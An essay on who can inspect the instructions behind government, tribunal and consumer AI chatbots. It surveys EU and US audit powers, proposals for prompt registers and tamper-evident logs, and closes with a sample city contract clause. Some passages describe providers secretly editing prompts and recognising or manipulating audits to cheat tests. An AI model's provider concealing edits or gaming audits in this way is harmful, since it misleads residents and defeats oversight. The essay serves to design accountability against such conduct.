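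Since 2018, European data protection authorities have been able to audit any organisation that handles personal data, enter its premises and order it to stop processing that data. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. But these powers cover only personal data, and a slanted answer about a candidate may not involve any. The authorities also have no power over courts acting in their judicial role.

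### The Digital Services Act and chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company pays for its audit and picks the auditor, but the law sets rules on independence and scope. The company must give the auditor access to the relevant data and premises. It must also publish the report, with some redactions, and respond to any recommendations. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

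Since October 2025, independent researchers can also apply for access to a platform's internal data to study risks to society, including risks to elections. A national regulator approves the researchers, so the platform doesn't choose who gets access. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The Act covers chatbots that form part of a designated service. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X had introduced Grok. Google's AI search summaries are part of Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023. A standalone chatbot is a harder case, because the Act was written for platforms and search engines. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was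 still assessing whether to designate it. The duties begin four months after a designation.

Annual audits would suit a system whose prompt rarely changes, but an auditor who looked only at the current prompt could miss a series of quick edits like those xAI made to Grok's. The Commission can order a company to keep documents and explain its algorithms between audits, but only if the Commission suspects a problem or is monitoring one.

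### Public auditors who have examined algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit has shown that a public auditor can audit government algorithms. In 2021 it published an auditing framework that covers governance, data and models, privacy, computer security and ethics. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied that framework to systems ranging from simple rules to more complex models. One checked photographs for identity documents, and another predicted where crime was likely.

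Only three of the nine systems met all the basic requirements. The other six had problems such as poor control over performance, possible bias or weak protection against unauthorised access. The police, for instance, did not check their crime prediction system for bias. Some agencies had outsourced the work without making sure they could oversee it. An outsider with black-box access would have struggled to discover most of this, because a system's answers do not show, for example, who can log in to it.

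None of the nine was a chatbot built on a modern language model. The audit is good evidence that public auditors can get access, find specific faults and publish them, but weaker evidence that they could detect a hidden instruction that affects one answer in 1,000.

The court then surveyed the whole central government. *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations. Although the court had already audited individual systems, only 5% of the 433 were in the public register of algorithms, and the organisations had assessed the risks of fewer than half.

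Auditors in other countries have since examined AI, focusing mostly on how agencies manage it. Australia's auditor reported in February 2025 that the tax office had not completed ethics assessments for about three-quarters of the AI models it was using. In the United States, the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that agencies had trouble getting technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals and did not regularly collect lessons from their purchases. For that report, the GAO reviewed 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed procurement officials, according to FedScoop. A month later, its *Artificial Intelligence* report on small business contracting found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently published its uses of AI as required.

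Canada's auditor general came closest to testing a public chatbot the way a claimant would use it. For her October 2025 report on the tax agency's contact centres, her staff asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six tax questions, and it answered two correctly. Six questions are far too few to measure an error rate, but they were enough to show a problem. Her office also had the power to ask the agency for the records behind the answers.

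Agencies have trouble finding AI experts, and their auditors probably do too. Even an auditor with full legal access to a system prompt needs staff who can test it.

### Private chatbots and arbitration

In the United States, no public body regularly audits consumer chatbots, but the Federal Trade Commission can investigate them. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets it order companies to answer questions and supply documents without first suspecting a violation. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about companion chatbots. It could use the same power to ask for system prompts and the reasons for changing them. It may publish its findings but not the companies' trade secrets.

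American law thus allows the commission to inspect private AI systems without their owners' consent, but the commission decides case by case whether to do so. It is independent of the companies but under growing presidential control, which matters if the government is suspected of having asked for the change.

Private arbitration has less protection, because no American public body has a routine right to inspect the instructions of the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI arbitrator. The AAA does not run the system for a federal agency, so the GAO's powers do not cover it. Freedom of information law does not apply to private bodies or the federal courts. The Federal Trade Commission generally has no jurisdiction over true nonprofits such as the AAA. A party can ask a court to set an award aside, and the judge might order some evidence about how the arbitrator reached it, but that evidence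 would concern only one case.

In the EU, an AI system that interprets facts or law in arbitration will come under market surveillance from December 2027. This could include a foreign system if people use its output in the EU, but not a system used in a purely American construction dispute.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online marketplaces to undergo annual audits, and bars platforms from relying on automation alone to decide sellers' appeals against suspensions. It is less useful in small disputes between buyers and sellers, such as one over a $30 parcel.

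| Function | Body with access | What it can see | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency's chatbot, US | GAO | Agency records, including its prompt, and some contractor records | Cannot order changes, and access to the provider's own text is uncertain |
| Federal agency's chatbot, US | Inspector general | Agency records and subpoenaed company documents | President can dismiss the inspector |
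| Federal agency's chatbot, US | Anyone, through freedom of information law | Existing agency records that no exemption covers | Long delays and no access to the system |
| Information chatbot run by a government, EU | National public auditor and data protection authority | Depends on national law, plus handling of personal data | Usually outside the AI Act's high-risk duties |
| Benefit decisions, EU | Market surveillance authority | Documentation, data and sometimes source code | Duties start in December 2027, or August 2030 for many existing systems |
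| Courts, EU | Market surveillance authority | The same, from December 2027 | May not interfere with judicial work |
| Courts, US | Mainly the courts themselves | Their own records | Freedom of information law excludes federal courts |
| Private arbitration, US | No public body routinely | Evidence that a judge orders in one case | No inspection across cases |
| Private arbitration, EU | Market surveillance authority | Documentation and data, from December 2027 | Systems for narrow or preparatory tasks may escape |
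| Consumer chatbots, US | Federal Trade Commission | Answers and documents that it orders companies to supply | No regular audits |
| Consumer chatbots, US | Auditors under the White House Accord | Whatever the company agrees to show | Company hires the auditor, and the commitment is voluntary |
| Consumer chatbots, EU | AI Office | Provider's documents and the model | Evaluates models on limited grounds |
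| Chatbots within very large platforms, EU | Yearly auditors, approved researchers and the Commission | Platform data and explanations of its algorithms | Separate chatbots are covered only if the Commission designates them |

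## Which inspection rights would close the gaps

Existing audit powers do not fully cover providers' own text, change logs or binding corrections. In the United States, they also leave gaps in arbitration and consumer chatbots. Academics and think tanks have proposed new rights to fill these gaps, and the US government has written a few similar rights into its own contracts.

### A public register of instructions

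*Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) argues that public bodies should keep their prompts in a shared repository that preserves every version. Each entry would record who wrote the prompt, what value it promotes, and the reason for every change. Under the strictest version of the proposal, organisations that represent affected groups could block a new prompt pending a time-limited review. A patients' group could then delay the heating agency's line about hospital stays before it misled anyone.

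Community groups in a North American city wrote 443 prompts for a pilot of this idea. A model recommended a compromise in 24% of 50 invented disputes about street planning when it used a single author's prompt, and in about half when it used prompts from the repository. The pilot is evidence that who writes the prompts affects the answers, but not that the compromises were better.

Government registers list AI systems rather than their prompts, and some keep no record of changes. Canada's first register covered more than 400 systems in November 2025, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) notes that German register platforms neither keep earlier versions nor require updates. It recommends that registers give each system a permanent identifier, keep old answers and retired entries visible, and mark whether a blank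 means the agency hasn't answered or is legally barred from answering. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) proposes including municipal systems as well as federal and state ones, so a city's benefits chatbot would need an entry.

The main objection to publishing prompts is that people could misuse them, which is why Britain's GDS keeps its prompts private. Mushkani suggests publishing the change log and authorship but letting only authorised reviewers read the prompts themselves. Even that would have helped reporters who were trying to understand America.gov's refusals. A public entry confirming only that someone had edited the system prompt at 12:30 pm on 29 September would have been of almost no use to an attacker.

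Published prompts can also give false reassurance. An agency could publish the instruction "always mention relevant exceptions" and run a chatbot that often omits them. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found conflicting claims about how reliably models follow system-level instructions. It warns of a "false sense of control" if regulators read the text without testing what the system does.

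### A log that its editor cannot rewrite

In their study of users' views on system prompts, Neumann and colleagues want organisations to log every change and the reason for it. The EU's code of practice for model providers gives evaluators the system prompt but does not require earlier versions or a change log, as *Prompt Governance?* points out, so what the evaluators read may soon be out of date.

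Tamper-evident logs are already in use. Public logs with linked fingerprints protect the certificates that browsers use to check websites. *Right to History* (2026) cites research in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. An agency might edit its prompt a few hundred times a year, so the log's size would not be an obstacle.

Such a log still misses edits that nobody records. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) proposes that several independent parties confirm each record, but these parties can't confirm an edit they aren't told about. A more direct safeguard is to make the chatbot's software load only instructions whose fingerprint appears in a log hosted by the auditor. To make a secret edit, someone would then have to tamper with the software as well as the prompt.

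### Notice of changes and tests of the live system

The General Services Administration's AI contract clause, still a proposal in the summer, took effect on 19 October 2026. Contractors must tell the government within seven days about any material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government may also run automated tests and suspend the model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, adds that the clause overrides a contractor's conflicting terms.

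The agency that runs the chatbot holds these rights, so they protect the government as a buyer but do not protect the public from the government.

The duty to give notice also depends on the contractor's judgement. A contractor who adds "keep answers short" to a benefits chatbot's instructions may see no increase in bias and report nothing. It would be safer to require notice of every change to the instructions and let the recipient decide which ones matter. Software can pick out the new lines, so even several hundred notices a year would be manageable.

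In its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), GSA also asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer a new major version alongside the old one for 30 days. An agency could use that time to ask both versions the same questions.

A company that recognises a test can cheat on it, as Volkswagen did. Under GSA's March draft, contractors would have supplied the tools for the government's tests, which could have made the tests easy to recognise. A system can also change during testing. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation.

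The cost of testing depends on its purpose. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measures how far access, data and computing power can replace one another in an audit, and finds that this varies with the task. For instance, access to a model's earlier layers helped to detect manipulation but did not help in every task. A law that sets one level of access for all audits could therefore waste money on some and leave others too weak.

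### Usage records and privacy

Mushkani proposes that agencies keep records linking each answer to the exact prompt that produced it. Without such records, an auditor may find a bad instruction but be unable to identify the people it misled.

The obvious objection is privacy. *VCT* (2026), which presents a design for verifiable transcripts of AI conversations, explains that the public logs used for web certificates don't suit private conversations. An agency can remove names and give an auditor a random sample, but a rare illness and a street name together may still identify someone. Police or immigration officers may also want the records, and people who fear this may stop asking for help. A law that requires agencies to keep conversations should therefore ban uses other than inspection.

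Setting deletion dates for records would also help. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that providers store a small amount of technical data about each answer and delete it after a fixed period unless the user requests an audit. For a benefits chatbot, that period should be at least as long as the time claimants have to appeal. The agency could also give each user a signed copy of the conversation that includes the prompt's fingerprint. The woman who asked about her heating allowance could then prove what the chatbot told her, even if the agency had kept no record.

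### Power over vendors

Congress could have the standard audit clause name the text that a provider adds to all its customers' systems, so that the GAO could obtain it.

Other proposals cover companies whether or not they sell to the government. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* describes a bipartisan bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would set disclosure requirements for the largest models. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, has drafted a model bill that would let regulators enforce disclosure rules for chatbot companies and let people sue companies that break them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, wants developers to be required to publish their system specifications and test results. It argues that this would inform the public without letting the government dictate an AI system's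 values. Support for compulsory disclosure is therefore bipartisan, although the think tank worries more about hidden ideology and EPIC about privacy.

Companies can object that their instructions are trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it reveals trade secrets after promising confidentiality. It owed none for data Monsanto had submitted knowing the law allowed disclosure. Governments are therefore in a much stronger position if they set the disclosure terms before they buy. Letting an auditor read the instructions in confidence would also do less commercial harm than publishing them.

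### Power to order corrections

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an outside supervisor, whom the organisation neither pays nor controls, the authority to stop an AI system. It also proposes that a named person answer for the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. It adds that a power to stop a system is only a claim until somebody has used or tested that power. The paper mainly concerns the most advanced AI companies, but it would apply the same questions to a hospital or factory that uses AI.

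After a bad edit to a benefits chatbot's instructions, restoring the previous version is often better than shutting the chatbot down, because a shutdown forces everyone who needs an answer to join a telephone queue.

Many public auditors can only recommend changes, because an auditor who orders a change becomes partly responsible for the result and may be reluctant to criticise it later. Letting auditors temporarily restore an earlier version, until a court or elected council decides, would keep this problem small.

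### Portals, tribunals and news chatbots

A state portal has the weakest case for secrecy. Its instructions work much like official rules, it has no competitors, and citizens can't switch to another government. It should normally publish its instructions in full, except for lines that describe its security or, if it also decides claims, give the thresholds that trigger a fraud check. The auditor would still read anything withheld.

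A tribunal should disclose its system's instructions to the parties before they argue the case. The subcontractor in the $40,000 dispute could then object to an instruction to apply written-order clauses strictly. Disclosure could also lead parties to write documents to please the system. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, raises the same worry about research grants and suggests a signed record for each application. An appeal board could check which model, prompt and scoring rules had handled the application without showing applicants the rules. The record would prove that the agency used the system it had declared, but not that the decision was fair.

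That much secrecy suits a competition for grants better than a legal dispute, where each side has a right to answer what counts against it. But disclosing the instructions only to the parties would favor those who are often in disputes. A contractor with fifty disputes a year would soon know the instructions well, while a subcontractor would see them once, after the contract was signed and the harm had occurred. Publishing the instructions would remove this advantage.

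In the United States, confidential inspection of a private news chatbot is easier to defend than compulsory publication. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that states may require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. The date a company changed its prompt might qualify, but its reasons for treating a political claim as misleading probably would not. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

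Confidential inspection does not force a company to speak in public, but courts might still object if the aim were to police its opinions. An official who reads a chatbot's political rules could also press the company to change them. Inspectors should therefore be independent of ministers. They should report whether the instructions match what the company tells its users, without judging whether its politics are acceptable.

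There is a good case for applying the same inspection rules to government services, dispute resolution and public information. The same model, with the same text from its provider, may run a portal, a tribunal's drafting tool and a news app. A voter who asks a news chatbot for the registration deadline needs a correct answer as much as one who asks the state. Separate rules also give companies a reason to move an instruction to wherever inspection is weakest. These points support requiring the same log and the same access for auditors everywhere. They are a weaker argument for publishing every private company's instructions, because companies, unlike agencies, have speech rights against the government.

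### Who should hold the rights

People affected by a system are often the first to notice a problem, but each sees only their own case. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public needs ways to challenge AI companies collectively, with independent information and a separation of powers. They are wary of consultations in which the company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. A claimants' organisation that could require an audit after, say, twenty similar complaints would have more influence than twenty people complaining separately.

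The other candidates each lack something.

- Courts can bind an agency, but have to wait for someone to sue.
- Regulators can order corrections, but a president or minister may control them.
- Legislatures can demand answers, but their interest often depends on party politics. In October 2026 the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on the retention of AI records and on vendor contracts, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Members of the minority can ask, but usually can't issue a subpoena.
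- Accredited researchers have the technical skill, but need funding and cannot order anything.

Public auditors seem the best choice for official systems, because they already have legal access and some independence, and can hire researchers. Claimants' groups should be able to trigger an audit, and courts should enforce access. An independent regulator suits private chatbots better, since public auditors usually examine how the state spends money.

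### Keeping the auditor independent

Whoever edits a system should not also verify it. An engineer who wrote "keep answers short" will naturally check whether the answers are short, and may never think of claimants who need longer ones.

Bodies that set standards have a similar conflict, because a bad result may show that the standard was wrong. *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, criticises a presidential order on these grounds. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set secret tests of AI models' cyber abilities and makes the final decision on which models meet the threshold. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres run the tests, with the director still making the decision. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but the Defense Department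 sponsors them, so they would be a poor choice to audit that department.

GSA's clause has the same weakness, because a vendor that failed the government's tests would have no independent tester to turn to. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to parts of the summer draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most of that language, but the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses.

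Formally independent auditors can also lose their independence. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, which gave the firm a strong reason not to upset its client. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. An auditor of AI systems could come to depend on consulting fees, the hope of a job, or the company's engineers to explain its system. Public auditors also face pressure from the politicians who set their budgets. Long appointments, a ban on consulting for the organisations they audit and a waiting period before joining one would all help.

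*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that, for one of its higher levels of assurance, several accredited auditors work with a company over many years. An oversight body would receive their unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. The proposal also lists what each level of audit cannot detect, such as problems outside the sample or long-running concealment. Every published audit should include such a list, because without one readers may take "we found no hidden instructions" to mean that there were none. Graham writes in *Disclosure Dilemmas* that even simple transparency laws have rarely reduced public risks without sustained effort.

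### The cost to small agencies

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that its testing programme would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. No town could pay this, but towns don't need to test a chatbot for advanced hacking abilities.

Requiring regular audits only where mistakes do the most harm would limit costs. The US telecommunications agency NTIA recommended compulsory independent audits for the highest-risk systems, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). Its examples were systems that directly affect people's physical safety or health, so a benefits chatbot would not obviously qualify, though losing a heating allowance can harm someone's health. Sharing the work would also limit costs. For example, a state auditor could write one set of test questions about state benefits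 and put them to every town's chatbot.

### Ways to need fewer audits

A city could buy chatbots from two suppliers and compare their answers. If only one had a hidden instruction about hospital stays, their answers would differ. Buying two costs more, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The comparison also fails if the same official writes the instructions for both.

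A publicly run model would remove the provider's hidden text and most arguments about trade secrets, so a public auditor could examine every layer. But the government would then control the training as well as the prompt. A publicly run model would therefore make more sense for a country whose main concern is a foreign supplier than for one whose citizens distrust the ministry that would run it.

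A guaranteed route to a person who knows the rules and can overrule the chatbot is the alternative that would help claimants most. If 1,000 people a year get the wrong deadline and one in twenty also speaks to a clerk, fifty people will bring the same mistake to staff who can recognise it and give them the right answer at once. A human route also preserves the knowledge an agency needs if it has to switch the chatbot off. But it is expensive, helps only people who think to ask again, and stops working as a check if the clerks read their answers from the same system.

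These alternatives limit the harm an edit can do before an auditor finds it, but none of them would reveal who made the edit or why.

### A contract clause for a city's benefits chatbot

A city can make inspection a condition of purchase without waiting for national law. A bill before the Massachusetts Legislature would confirm that local communities may set the terms on which they use AI systems, and may refuse or stop using them. The following clause is written for a city whose auditor does not report to the mayor or the benefits department.

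1. "Standing instructions" means all text and settings that shape the chatbot's answers before a resident writes to it. They include filters, stored answers, search settings and any text that the model's provider adds.
2. Nobody, including City staff, may change the standing instructions before sending the City Auditor's log the old and new versions, the reason, and the names of the people who made and approved the change. In an emergency, the Contractor may send this entry up to four hours afterwards.
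3. The City Auditor may copy the live standing instructions and question the live chatbot at any time, without notice and from accounts that the Contractor cannot identify.
4. The Contractor shall keep each conversation for 12 months with the version of the instructions that produced it. The City Auditor may read samples without names. Nobody may use the conversations for any other purpose, except to run the service or help the resident concerned.
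5. The City Auditor may order the Contractor to restore earlier standing instructions for up to 14 days. Only a public vote of the City Council may end the order sooner.
6. The Contractor shall obtain the model provider's agreement to these terms, or tell the City before signing which terms the provider refuses.
7. If a change breaks this clause and misleads residents, the City shall notify those it can identify and reopen their claims. The Contractor shall pay the cost if it or its provider made the change.
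8. Only a public vote of the City Council may waive any part of this clause.

Suppose that on 3 February someone adds the line that hides the hospital exception. The chatbot answers 4,000 questions a day, and four of them mention a hospital stay.

If the contractor's engineer logs the change, the auditor's software marks the new line the same day. The auditor asks both versions about hospital stays, finds that the new one omits the exception, and orders the old one restored. Perhaps four residents have received a wrong answer, and the stored conversations show which ones. Under GSA's clause, the same engineer could have decided, without reporting the change, that the line did not materially increase bias.

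If the engineer doesn't log the line, the auditor finds it in the next unannounced copy of the live instructions. With weekly copies, this takes at most seven days, during which the line affects about 28 answers. The contractor has broken the clause and pays to put things right.

The hardest change to detect is a line in the provider's own text when the provider has refused to let anyone see that text, because the auditor can only ask the system questions. Suppose the city's rules contain 120 exceptions and the auditor asks about each one five times a week, for a total of 600 questions. An unaltered system mentions the right exception 90% of the time, while the altered one mentions the hospital exception only 6% of the time. If the auditor investigates whenever an exception appears in no more than one of its five replies, the first weekly test has about a 97% chance of catching the change,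 and a false alarm would occur about once every 18 weeks. The auditor would know that something had changed but could not prove who changed it, a risk the city accepted when it signed.

The benefits director might also order the edit to save money. The log would then record the director's name and reason, and the auditor could restore the old line for 14 days. After that, the city could put the new line back. The clause cannot stop elected officials from choosing a bad instruction, but the auditor would see it, and residents could ask the council why it was chosen.
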